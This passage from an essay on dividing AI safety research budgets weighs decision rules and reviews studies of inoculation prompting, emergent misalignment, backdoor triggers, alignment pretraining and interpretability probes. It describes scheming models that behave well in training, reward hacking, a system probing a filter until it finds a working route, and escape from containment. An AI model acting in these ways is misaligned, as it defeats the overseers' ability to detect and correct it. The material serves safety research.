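Adding a little money to a line with expected payoff v and share x gains v / (2√x) per unit. At the best split, this gain is equal for all three lines, since otherwise she could do better by moving money from one to another. So √x must be proportional to v, and x to v². The values of v² are 40.96, 22.09 and 28.09, which gives 45% to character work, 24% to hidden goals and 31% to containment. The total is worth about 9.5, compared with 6.4 if she put everything into character work.

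The shares depend a good deal on how quickly returns diminish. If a line's payoff grows with xᵃ, with a between 0 and 1, the best shares are proportional to v raised to the power 1/(1 − a). Karnofsky's guess corresponds to an a of about 0.3 and gives character work 42%, hidden goals 27% and containment 32%. With an a of 0.9, which is close to constant returns, the shares are 84%, 4% and 13%. People who agree about the pictures can disagree sharply about the budget if they differ on how many good projects are left to fund.

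All these curves also unrealistically give the first dollar spent on any line of research an unlimited marginal payoff, so every line gets some funding, however poor it is. In practice, a line may not have even one project worth funding, and then its share should be zero.

### How much the invented numbers matter

Karnofsky recognised that most of the parameters in a calculation like this would be "very poorly grounded and non-robust". The problem is worse for views of what language models are, where both the credences and the payoffs are guesses. But some errors do much less harm than others.

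Suppose the funder has swapped the credences, and the correct ones are 0.3 for the persona picture and 0.5 for the agent picture. The expected payoffs become 4.8 for character work, 6.1 for hidden goals and 5.5 for containment. With constant returns, she should have put everything into hidden goals, and putting everything into character work achieves 21% less. With square-root returns, the best shares become 25%, 41% and 33%, and her original split is still within 3% of the best possible result. An equal split, which requires no estimates of credences or payoffs, is within 1% of the best result under her original credences.

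This tolerance depends on the payoffs being of similar size. If character work had an expected payoff of 64 instead of 6.4, the best split would give it almost 99% of the budget, and an equal split would achieve only about two-thirds as much. Karnofsky's example is farm animal welfare. Using estimates of what campaigns against cages and malaria charities achieve, he calculated that the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a person's, but they do no good if hens do not suffer in any way that matters. With ratios like that, even a small credence that the two years count equally can outweigh diminishing returns.

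His argument for spreading money therefore applies only where the options look roughly comparable. He imagined ten worldviews, meaning sets of debatable beliefs that each favour a certain kind of giving, with one five times as good as any other. If a tenth of the money achieves 1 under an ordinary worldview, it achieves 5 under the best one. Spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14, while putting all of it into the best worldview achieves only 10, because ten times as much money only doubles the result.

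The invented numbers are more useful for identifying which disagreements would change the decision than for setting the percentage of effort each intervention gets. Here, a claim that one line of work is a hundred times better than another matters far more than the difference between credences of 0.3 and 0.5.

### Variance and catastrophe

The word "portfolio" comes from finance, where people usually have another reason to diversify. Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of portfolio selection concerns an investor who wants a high expected return but dislikes variance. Her hundredth share in a company earns the same rate as her first, so returns to each investment are constant. She diversifies because different investments tend to do badly at different times, so a mixture fluctuates less.

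In the worked example with constant returns, putting the whole safety budget into character work has an expected payoff of 6.4 and a standard deviation of about 3.7. Moving half of it to containment lowers the expected payoff to 5.85 and the standard deviation to about 1.7. An investor might well accept that trade, but it is less obvious that a funder should, since she gives up some expected reduction in risk only to make the result more predictable.

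Karnofsky argued that a philanthropist has no special reason to fear failure, because achieving nothing is not like going bankrupt. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which draws on his essay, later repeated the point. An investor who loses everything cannot invest again and may not be able to pay her rent. A foundation whose grants fail has wasted the money, but the harm does not grow faster than the amount wasted. On this view, diminishing returns are a good reason to diversify, but dislike of variance is not.

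In AI safety, failure could mean a catastrophe that nobody recovers from. Whether this adds a second reason to diversify depends on what the payoffs measure. Suppose each unit of payoff lowers the probability of a single catastrophe by one percentage point, starting from 20%. With constant returns, putting everything into character work lowers the probability to 13.6%, averaged over the pictures, and putting everything into containment lowers it to 14.7%. The funder should prefer 13.6% however much she dreads the catastrophe. Greater dread multiplies the value of each percentage point by the same factor in every line of work, so it doesn't change the split.

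Fear of catastrophe matters to the allocation if failure would be worse under some pictures than others. Suppose failure would be twice as bad under the agent picture, because an agent that escapes control is harder to stop than a character that goes wrong. Doubling the payoffs in that column makes the expected payoffs 7.0 for character work, 7.7 for hidden goals and 7.1 for containment. With constant returns, the whole budget now goes to hidden goals, so the difference in severity changes which work she should fund but is no reason to divide the budget.

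Risk aversion gives a reason to spread research effort across interventions when a disaster can be partial. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) describes an invented case in which everyone in a community has caught a fatal disease called x-pox. Only one of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, so that everyone lives or everyone dies, or give each treatment to half the people, so that half are certain to survive. If the treatments are equally likely to work, the expected number of survivors is the same either way, but someone who thinks the death of everyone is more than twice as bad as the death of half will split the treatments. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either choice.

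Splitting helps in the x-pox case because each treatment affects only the person who takes it. Manski points out that carbon emissions are different, because emissions anywhere affect the climate everywhere. AI could resemble either case. If the danger is that assistants give harmful advice to their own users, using different safeguards at different companies protects some of those users. But if one uncontrolled system could harm everyone, dividing the companies between two safeguards, only one of which works, guarantees that some systems are unsafe. Research on both safeguards is still worthwhile, because every company can adopt the one that turns out to work.

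### Rules that need no credences

A funder who does not trust her credences enough to calculate with them can use a decision rule that needs only the payoffs. One such rule is maximin, which picks the option whose worst result is best. With constant returns, the worst payoff is 2 for character work, 1 for hidden goals and 5 for containment, so she picks containment. Splitting the money would lower her worst payoff, because if the pattern-matching picture is right, containment achieves 5 and the other two lines achieve less.

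Maximin is extremely cautious. Even if character work had a payoff of 1,000 under the persona picture, she would put everything into containment, because only the worst payoff in each row counts.

Savage suggested in 1951 that people should look at regret instead. The regret of a choice is the gap between what it achieves and what the best choice would have achieved under the picture that proves right. Under minimax regret, the funder makes her largest possible regret as small as she can. Manski uses this rule to choose between an established treatment, whose value W is known, and a new one whose value lies somewhere between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. If a fraction b of the population gets the new treatment, the regret is at most (U − W)(1 − b) when the new treatment is better, and at most (W − L)b when it is worse. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens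 when

b = (U − W) / (U − L).

He applies this to a school programme. Pupils complete 2.7 of four high-school grades on average under the existing curriculum. The average under the new one is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 4. The formula gives the new programme to (4 − 2.7) / 4 = 32.5% of pupils. It divides the population even though returns are constant and the planner has no particular dislike of variance. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, a lecture Manski gave the same year, shows that minimax regret leads to divided allocations in a large class of planning problems. He was still recommending the rule in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025).

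The same balancing works for the safety budget. With constant returns the best possible payoff is 10 under the persona picture, 10 under the agent picture and 5 under the pattern-matching picture. Each line of work then has these regrets if it gets the whole budget:

| Line of work | Persona | Agent | Pattern-matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and training data | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Reward redesign and search for hidden goals | 7 | 0 | 4 |
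| Containment and incident response | 5 | 4 | 0 |

If a share c goes to character work and the rest to hidden goals, the regret is 7(1 − c) under the persona picture and 8c under the agent picture. The two are equal when c is 7/15, at 56/15, or about 3.73. The regret under the pattern-matching picture is only 2.6. Containment has a regret of 5 under the persona picture and 4 under the agent picture, so replacing part of this mix with containment would raise the regret under both. The funder should give 7/15 to character work, 8/15 to hidden goals and nothing to containment.

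Maximin recommends containment, while minimax regret, also a cautious rule, advises against it. The mixture of character work and hidden goals achieves about 6.3 under both the persona and agent pictures, while containment achieves 5 and 6. But if the pattern-matching picture is right, the mixture achieves only 2.4 and containment achieves 5. Maximin rejects the mixture because 2.4 is the lowest payoff in the table. Under minimax regret, the same result counts as a shortfall of 2.6, since no option achieves more than 5 under that picture. The mixture has a larger shortfall elsewhere, so this one doesn't affect how the rule ranks it. A funder who wants some guaranteed protection will prefer maximin, and one who is more afraid of missing a large opportunity will prefer minimax regret.

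Under minimax regret, the best split between existing lines of work can change greatly when a new one is proposed. Suppose someone proposes a fourth line, with a payoff of 12 if the pattern-matching picture is right and 0 otherwise. The funder now minimizes her largest regret by giving 21% to the new line, 70% to containment, 9% to character work and nothing to hidden goals. Containment has gone from nothing to most of the budget, although nobody has learned anything new about it. This happens because the new option raises the best possible payoff under the pattern-matching picture, and the old split falls far short of it. An advocate could therefore shift money between existing lines just by proposing a new one.

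The rules give much more similar splits when returns diminish. With square-root returns, the best splits between character work, hidden goals and containment, in that order, are as follows:

| Rule | Constant returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected payoff | 100%, 0%, 0% | 45%, 24%, 31% |
| Maximin | 0%, 0%, 100% | 38%, 2%, 60% |
| Minimax regret | 47%, 53%, 0% | 33%, 39%, 28% |

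With diminishing returns, character work gets at least 33% of the budget under each rule, and containment gets at least 28%. The search for hidden goals gets between 2% and 39%, so most of the remaining disagreement is about its share. The search achieves almost nothing if the model is a pattern matcher, and under maximin that case determines the budget.

*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a summary of work by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, explains that if a person is highly and similarly unsure about every option, dividing her money equally comes close to maximising the lowest expected value she might get. The safety budget doesn't quite meet this condition, because the payoff of containment hardly varies between pictures of what language models are, while the payoffs of the other lines of research vary a lot.

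All of these rules still require judgement about pictures. The funder has to estimate payoffs, which may be harder than estimating credences, and decide which pictures to include as columns in the table. Under maximin, a far-fetched picture that she would give a credence of 0.001 can determine the whole split. The table also leaves out any picture that nobody has thought of.

### Fixing the safety share in advance

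*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also uses minimax regret to study how much computing power should go to safety. It models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the starting case, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Capability grows over 18 months, and the probability of a catastrophe without extra safety effort is 75%. Gan takes this figure from a published scenario, not from data.

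A regulator in this model has to fix the shares before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan considers thirteen possibilities, which differ in, for example, how productive safety research is and whether its findings carry over to stronger models. The regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long any advance in capability can be delayed. The regulator then picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret among those that meet these limits under every possibility. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with what a fully informed regulator would have chosen.

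In ten of the thirteen possibilities, safety research does not make models more capable, and the fixed rule is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the informed choice. In the other three, safety research does make models more capable, and the largest regret is several points, for instance 5.9 in one of the main cases. Gan attributes the difference to how much cost and delay the regulator can accept. If safety research has no effect on capability, she knows in advance what each split will cost customers and how much delay it will cause, and the ranking of the splits she can accept hardly changes with the productivity of safety research. If safety research also speeds up capability, the same split causes less delay and costs customers less, so an informed regulator would have put more effort into safety.

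A rule can have small regret and still lead to a bad outcome. In one case, where danger continues after capability stops growing, the chosen rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, and the informed choice does hardly any better. The comparison also covers only rules that keep the shares constant.

Gan's model gives the amount of computing power that safety research should get. It does not distinguish between research topics, so a laboratory cannot use it to choose between studying the Assistant's character and looking for hidden goals. But a laboratory that is still arguing about what its models are can reserve the computing power first and divide it later. The exception for work that also advances capability could matter here, because training a more reliable character may also make a product more useful. A laboratory might want to count that effect before it fixes the share.

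### Portfolio arguments in AI safety

Researchers were making portfolio arguments before language models became the main concern. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) observed that safety researchers make different assumptions about future systems. Some expect these to resemble present systems and run tests on those, while others try to derive safe designs from first principles. She recommended supporting a line of research if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions, so that "at least some of us will be right". For example, she considered the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's controversial work quite useful because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also wanted more people to study systems built from many separately trained parts, and mentioned the idea of awarding grants by lottery among proposals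 that pass a quality check.

Krakovna gives no weights, and her argument is easiest to assess as a case of diminishing returns. Suppose one successful project is enough to solve the problem, and each project has a 50% chance of success if its picture is right and no chance otherwise. With the credences from the example, one project based on the persona picture has a 25% chance of solving the problem. A second adds only 12.5 percentage points, because some of its successes overlap with the first project's. A project based on the less likely agent picture adds 15 points. A project based on the pattern-matching picture, which has a credence of 0.2, adds only 10, less than the second persona project. The argument therefore supports funding work on some neglected assumptions but not all of them. Krakovna's category of "reasonable" assumptions has to exclude a good deal, and the goal of coverage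 alone doesn't determine how much.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applied the idea to the company's own research. It set out three scenarios, in which making advanced AI safe is fairly easy, difficult but possible, or essentially impossible, and declined to bet on any one of them. The company planned most of its contribution for the middle scenario, where it thought safety research could make the most difference. If safety proved impossible, it would collect evidence of this and warn the world's institutions. Weighing payoffs as well as credences is sensible, because even a likely scenario may deserve little safety research if the research would change nothing there. But the scenarios concern how hard the problem is, and a company could spread its effort across all three while assuming the same picture of a language model.

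Open Philanthropy's version covers whole causes, such as global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Besides diminishing returns, Karnofsky argued from fairness. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would give some to the others' causes. By his estimate of diminishing returns, the rich person would give up at most half of what she could have achieved by her own standards, and the others would gain far more. He also thought that a funder with staff in several fields can change direction quickly if its views change.

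Coefficient Giving's main argument for dividing its money between worldviews is now a moral one. It holds that some worldviews have no common scale because they disagree about what kind of thing matters, so it divides money according to how credible it finds each one. This argument does not carry over to views about the nature of language models. People who disagree about whether an assistant has goals of its own disagree about a fact, which evidence could in principle settle. They can still agree that they want fewer disasters, and can compare interventions by how many they prevent. The remaining reasons to divide research effort are diminishing returns and the practical advantage of having people ready in more than one field.

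OpenAI made a similar case in February 2026, when it gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research worth more than £27 million in total. It argued that nobody yet knows which approaches will last, and that "uncorrelated" work outside the company becomes especially important if the dominant methods stop working as models grow. The UK's AI Security Institute chose the fund's first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and points to the range of fields they cover, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. But projects in different fields can still share assumptions. If an economist and a mathematician both assume that a model has fixed goals, their projects would count as one bet by Krakovna's standard.

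### Who should specialise

A field can divide its effort well even if each researcher works on only one intervention. Suppose one researcher can complete four units of character work a year or one unit of work on hidden goals, and another can complete two units of either. If both split their time equally, they complete three units of character work and one and a half on hidden goals. If the first does only character work and the second works only on hidden goals, they complete four and two. The shares the funder calculates apply to the field's total effort, and researchers should fill them according to what they do best, though career considerations may lead them to choose other work.

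The same holds for organisations. According to Business Today (2026), OpenAI said that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outside teams can explore ideas that may not suit any one organisation's plans. This would justify a company concentrating on a few methods, provided others have the money and access to pursue the rest. Outsiders cannot easily take up the neglected work if it also needs the most advanced models.

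Returns may increase before they diminish, which is a problem for small budgets. A research group needs a few experienced people, some equipment and time to learn before it produces much. Suppose that in the worked example, with square-root returns, a line achieves nothing unless it gets at least 40% of the budget. Three lines cannot all reach that level, so the funder does best to drop the search for hidden goals and give 59% to character work and 41% to containment. If the minimum is more than half, she should put everything into character work. If she had four times as much money, the same minimum in dollars would be a much smaller share of her budget, and she could support all three lines.

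In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) suggests a similar pattern for the size of grant-makers. He runs a global health fund that gives away $3 million a year, which he says is too little to support even one well-established organisation properly. He thinks it could do a great deal at $50 million to $100 million. He expects small funds to gain from growing or merging, but considers diversification defensible once a fund gives hundreds of millions a year, and essential when it gives billions. He says this is not a developed model, and declares a conflict of interest because he advises donors and would benefit if they spread their money. He also acknowledges that having more funders has drawbacks, since two of them may unknowingly pay for the same project, and one enthusiastic backer is enough for a harmful project to go ahead.

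Lewars's proposal is mainly about who makes funding decisions, but that also affects what gets funded. He says Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. A small donor can reasonably back a single line of work, as Coefficient Giving itself advises, because other donors fund the rest. A funder that supplies most of a field's money cannot rely on this, because how it divides its budget largely determines how the whole field's funding is divided.

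## Interventions that pay off under several pictures

Safety researchers often recommend an intervention because it should help whatever a language model turns out to be. That claim can mean that the intervention is the best choice under every picture, that it is acceptable under every picture, or that it leaves people free to change course later. An intervention can have one of these merits without the others.

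### Dominance, acceptability and open options

One intervention dominates another if it achieves at least as much under every picture and more under at least one. A funder can then choose between them without any credences, provided her choice doesn't affect which picture is true. Dominance is rare between whole lines of work. In the worked example, character work achieves most under the persona picture, the search for hidden goals under the agent picture, and containment under the pattern-matching picture, so none of them dominates another. Dominance is more common between two versions of the same intervention. If two monitors cost the same and one catches everything the other does and more, a developer should buy that one whatever she thinks a language model is.

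An intervention is acceptable under every picture if it never does badly, even if it is never the best. Containment, with payoffs of 5, 6 and 5, looks like a good example. Each specialised intervention does poorly under at least one picture, but the budget can be split among them, so the fair comparison is between containment and a mixture of them that costs the same, rather than with each one alone.

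Minimax regret gave 7/15 of the budget to character work and 8/15 to the search for hidden goals. With constant returns, that mixture compares with containment as follows:

| Use of the whole budget | Persona | Agent | Pattern-matching | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of character work and search for hidden goals | 6.27 | 6.27 | 2.4 | 5.49 |
| Containment and incident response | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |

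Containment beats the mixture only if the model is a pattern matcher, so the case for funding it as a broadly useful intervention depends on how likely the funder thinks the pattern-matching picture is. At a credence of 20%, the mixture is slightly ahead. If she raises that credence and keeps the other two in the same proportion, containment overtakes the mixture at about 26%. If containment achieved only 2 under the pattern-matching picture, the mixture would beat it under every picture. Containment would then not be worth funding, even though it would still do some good whatever the model was.

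When returns diminish, she should make this comparison for the next dollar, because some containment may be worth funding even if spending the whole budget on it is not.

An intervention keeps options open if it makes later changes of plan easier, even if it does no good in itself. Saving a copy of a network before post-training does not reduce any risk, but it lets a developer start again from the copy, without paying for pre-training again, if she later decides that post-training gave the model unwanted goals. Publishing the network's parameters removes options, because she cannot take them back if she changes her mind about what the network is. An option's value depends on how likely someone is to learn something in time and act on it. The saved copy is worth little to a company that would never pay to train the model again.

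### Adversaria and Basinland

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argued for broadly useful techniques in an October 2025 talk. Edmund Lau and others wrote up the talk as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving borrowed the form of his argument from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds that differ in which unproven assumptions about computational difficulty are true. Irving's two worlds differ in what makes alignment difficult.

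In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so a safeguard has to hold in the worst case. In Basinland, alignment is still hard, but nothing is working against the developer. Training pulls a system towards one of several stable regions of behaviour, or basins. If developers can get it close enough to a good basin, automated methods and other AI systems can bring it the rest of the way. Irving doesn't claim to know which world is real, and thinks the way people train and deploy AI may determine which.

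He concludes that techniques useful in both worlds are "more robust bets" than techniques that assume one of them. One of his examples is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, which could help defend against the worst case and distinguish good basins from bad ones. Another is evaluations that produce evidence about which world we are in.

These worlds don't correspond neatly to the pictures. A network with its own goals is the most obvious way to end up in Adversaria, but a capable character with a paranoid or ambitious streak could exploit gaps just as well. A network whose only hidden goal is easy to satisfy might leave its developer in Basinland. So someone can be confident in the persona picture and still want safeguards that would hold in Adversaria.

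Irving thinks that several incomplete safeguards can add up to one that works in Basinland, but that an incomplete safeguard is dangerous in Adversaria because it creates a false sense of security. Some entries in the funder's table would then be negative. A detector that catches careless lies reduces risk if the model has nothing to hide, but raises it if a clean result persuades a company to release a model that lies carefully. Judged only by its test scores, the detector would seem useful in both worlds.

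The interventions Irving prefers, which help in both worlds, also need to be compared with a mixture of specialised ones. Interpretability may help in both worlds, but a field might still achieve more by having some people work on security and others on steering training. Irving doesn't estimate payoffs, and the Alignment Project, which he was speaking for, funds many separate bets. His preference is most convincing for evaluations that show which world we are in, since neither specialised programme would necessarily produce that information.

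### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a more concrete candidate. The training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour, and later prompts do not. Marks and colleagues explain the technique by what such training implies about the Assistant's character. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Two groups developed the technique at the same time. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it on four kinds of flawed data. In one case, they trained the base model Qwen-2-7B on programming problems whose solutions hard-coded the answer to the visible test. They counted a new solution as correct only if it also passed two tests the model had not seen. Models trained with instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" cheated less and solved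 more problems than those trained without them. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, although every training example was a cheat. It had probably learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples.

Models trained on the other data learned to rate restaurants by whether a review mentioned ambiance, to flatter users who proposed answers to mathematics problems, and to write rude replies on Reddit. Inoculation reduced all three behaviors, though not with every wording. In the flattery experiment, an instruction to behave as if the user's answer were right became much less effective when the experimenters changed "behave" to "respond".

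Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually inoculate the model better. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, the Qwen base model, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, yet they still inoculated the model. This fits poorly with the explanation from character, which says the instruction works because it makes the cheating unsurprising. The model may have learned what the instructions meant during training.

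Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) concentrated on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow dataset makes a model misbehave broadly. They trained GPT-4.1 on three such datasets, one of which contained only eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misbehaviour for all three datasets. They also tested a backdoor, a trigger that switches bad behaviour on, by training the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with an odd string of characters in the prompt and 6,000 of secure code without it. An instruction describing the model as evil whenever the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, and the developer did not need to know the trigger to write this instruction.

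Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted output less surprising, which reduces the pressure from training to change the model's behaviour everywhere. That could be true of either a character or a system that only associates outputs with cues.

Later work shows that the behaviour often survives. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and then questioned it under other system prompts. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

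In another of their experiments, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When a question used that format, a model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The experimenters then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven gave that name in at most 1% of answers. When the experimenters put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led models to give the name in a substantial share of answers. Models trained with a different inoculation instruction did so only when the prompt was very close to that instruction, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the instruction's wording.

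All of these models trained on text written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own output. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by having GPT-4.1 generate wrong answers to trivia questions and then training it on them. When they restored the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. Harmless variations on the instruction no longer had any effect. But when they repeated the comparison with Qwen3-32B, training on its own output did not reliably help. This matters in practice because, they report, Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models.

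In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller Qwen models were trained with actual reinforcement learning. With an inoculating sentence in the prompt, they exploited a flaw in the test in nearly every attempt. They almost never did once the experimenters removed the sentence, which the paper takes as a sign that the models had not deeply absorbed the habit. The Hitler experiment is a reason for caution, since those models also seemed to behave normally until a prompt resembled their training. To address this problem, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes that after inoculation, the developer restore the inoculating instruction and train the model to answer as it would have without it.

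Inoculation should help most under the persona picture, because it prevents bad examples from changing the Assistant's character, though it may leave behind a second character attached to a cue. It should also help if the model is a pattern matcher, because the bad output is then tied to the cue and mostly disappears without it. On this view, any text that shares words with the inoculation instruction might bring the bad output back. This fits rather well with the effect of "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which brought the bad output back even though a character who understood the sentence would have obeyed it.

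Inoculation is less promising under the agent picture. A network that already seeks reward for its own sake will keep cheating wherever cheating earns reward, with or without permission. The method also requires developers to know which behaviour they want to prevent, but a schemer behaves well in training, so they would see nothing to inoculate against. At best, inoculation might stop reward hacking from growing into a more general motive, but none of these experiments tested that on a network known to have goals of its own.

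Inoculation may also make models more willing to misbehave when a user asks them to, as it did with two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. They think more examples of refusal could correct this.

### Good examples of AI in pre-training data

Inoculation deals with bad examples in post-training. A developer can also add good examples earlier, so that the network already expects AI systems to behave well when it becomes an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained networks with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only what the text contained about AI. They trained one network on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems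 faced high-stakes choices and chose well for one network and badly for the other.

To compare them, the experimenters wrote 4,174 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4.5, each with one aligned action and one misaligned action that would be useful to an AI with bad goals. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers or to the model's own values. For 2,671 of the scenarios, taken from articles about AI safety, they also generated thousands of matching training documents. They held back the rest, which came from textbooks, to see whether the effect would spread. The networks chose the misaligned action at these rates before post-training:

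| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because their documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, whereas the network trained on filtered text had hardly encountered such choices. The difference persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the network trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. However, average performance on general tests fell by two to four percentage points.

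Another advantage of the good examples is that a developer can add them late. When the experimenters put the documents only into the last 1% of training before post-training, the finished assistant chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout. A company could therefore take a base model it already has, try one set of examples, and try another if it changes its mind about what a good AI character should be like. With filtering, it would have to choose what to remove before pre-training began.

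These effects are large, but the test was narrow. Each scenario was a single question with two possible answers, and the models were too small to be tested on longer tasks that required them to act. Their post-training also included no reinforcement learning on checked answers, which many companies now use heavily. The good examples did not protect against emergent misalignment, and Tice and colleagues still consider inoculation one of the best defences against it.

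The persona picture predicts the result, since in that picture the Assistant resembles the AI characters in the training data. The pattern-matching picture also predicts much of it, because a network trained on thousands of documents in which the AI picks the safe option should assign that option a higher probability. The results on the held-back scenarios are some evidence against simple repetition, although those scenarios share the others' format and kinds of risk. This overlap is good news for a funder, because adding such documents reduces risk under both pictures, at least in situations that resemble the documents.

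If the network can have goals of its own, its choice of the approved answer is poor evidence about them, because a scheming network would choose it too, though a network of this size is unlikely to be scheming. Tice and colleagues offer another reason to expect some benefit, which they leave for future work. A network that starts post-training inclined to behave well might be less likely to pick up a bad goal early on and then protect it by pretending to be aligned. They also point out that some text, such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, could help a model evade oversight. So under the agent picture, a developer may have more reason to remove certain documents than to add good ones.

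### Audits of a model's internals

Neither kind of training data guarantees a good character, so developers also want to check the resulting model. To test for a trait such as deception, an auditor records the network's internal activity on text that displays the trait and on text that does not. She then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart, and runs it while the Assistant is working. According to Marks and colleagues, Anthropic uses such probes in its pre-release audits.

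They argue that such audits will remain workable if personas explain behaviour, partly because the pre-training text contains many examples of each trait. They also expect the network to represent a trait while the Assistant displays it, and cite Wang and others, who found a feature in GPT-4o that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and in versions of the model that narrow training had made misaligned. Strengthening or weakening this feature made misbehaviour more or less common.

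This supports audits for familiar kinds of bad characters. It helps much less with a network whose goals belong to no character, because the auditor would have no labelled examples of how such a network deceives. She could search its internals without a list of traits in mind, but she would still have to work out what she had found. Irving makes the related point that methods for looking inside a model still need a human to judge which behaviour is good.

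Researchers sometimes plant a hidden goal in a model to see whether auditors can find it. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes one such exercise by Anthropic. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about a reward-seeking persona, then trained it to display some of that persona's traits, and it went on to display others. The planted goal therefore belonged to a character. Finding it is an achievement, but it is better evidence that audits can expose a bad character than that they can expose a shoggoth.

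If a model is a pattern matcher, an audit might show that an answer depends on a spurious cue, such as the mention of ambiance in a restaurant review. The developer could usually find this with less effort by changing the cue and checking whether the answer changes.

Irving's claim that interpretability is useful in both worlds therefore holds better for some methods than for others. Probes for human traits are useful mainly if the persona picture is right. They may even do harm if the agent picture is right and a company treats a clean result as permission to release a model. Methods that describe a network's internal structure without assuming human traits are more likely to be useful generally, but are harder to use to judge a particular model.

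### Containment and incident response

Containment doesn't depend on knowing what a system is like inside. When a restriction fails or a monitor raises an alarm, incident responders stop the system, withdraw its access, repair the damage and look for the cause before starting it again. Irving thinks monitoring and incident response matter even in Basinland, which is "not safe, only non-adversarial". For Adversaria, he wants tightly restricted deployment with guarantees of information security.

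A filter can stop most of a pattern matcher's harmful mistakes by itself, but it gives little protection against a system that keeps trying to cause harm unless people also respond to the attempts it blocks. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter blocks 99% of harmful actions. If a pattern matcher makes 1,000 harmful mistakes, about 10 get through. Now suppose that a system is trying to cause one particular harm and can attempt it in 1,000 ways, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. If people shut it down after the first blocked attempt, its chance falls to 1%, because it has to succeed on the first try.

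Even the 1% is optimistic, because it assumes that the first attempt is no better than a random one. A capable system could behave well until it found a route it expected to work, so the filter's worst gap would matter more than its average one. Containment's payoff of 6 under the agent picture assumes restrictions good enough to stop such a system. If the developer designed hers only to stop accidents, and their payoff under that picture is 1, she needs a credence of about 52% in the pattern-matching picture, rather than 26%, before containment beats the mixture of specialised work.

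Under the persona picture, requiring approval for actions such as moving money mainly protects against causes of bad behavior that nobody has found yet. A developer cannot test every prompt that might bring out a suppressed character, as the work on inoculation shows, but she can limit what whichever character appears is able to do. If a prompt does bring one out, she has to respond across all copies of the model, because the same prompt will work on the others. A pattern matcher's mistakes also need a response across all copies, because every copy will repeat them until someone corrects them.

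Containment is also reversible. A developer can relax a restriction when she learns more about the model, but she cannot recall a copy that has escaped. In the meantime, the restriction makes the model less useful, and commercial pressure may lead her to relax it before she has learned anything.

### Evidence gathered under one picture

Claims that an intervention is useful under several pictures are hard to test, because an experiment on a current model measures the effect only under whichever picture fits that model. If the model's behaviour comes mostly from a character, the result belongs in the persona column of the funder's table, and the numbers in the agent column still come from argument.

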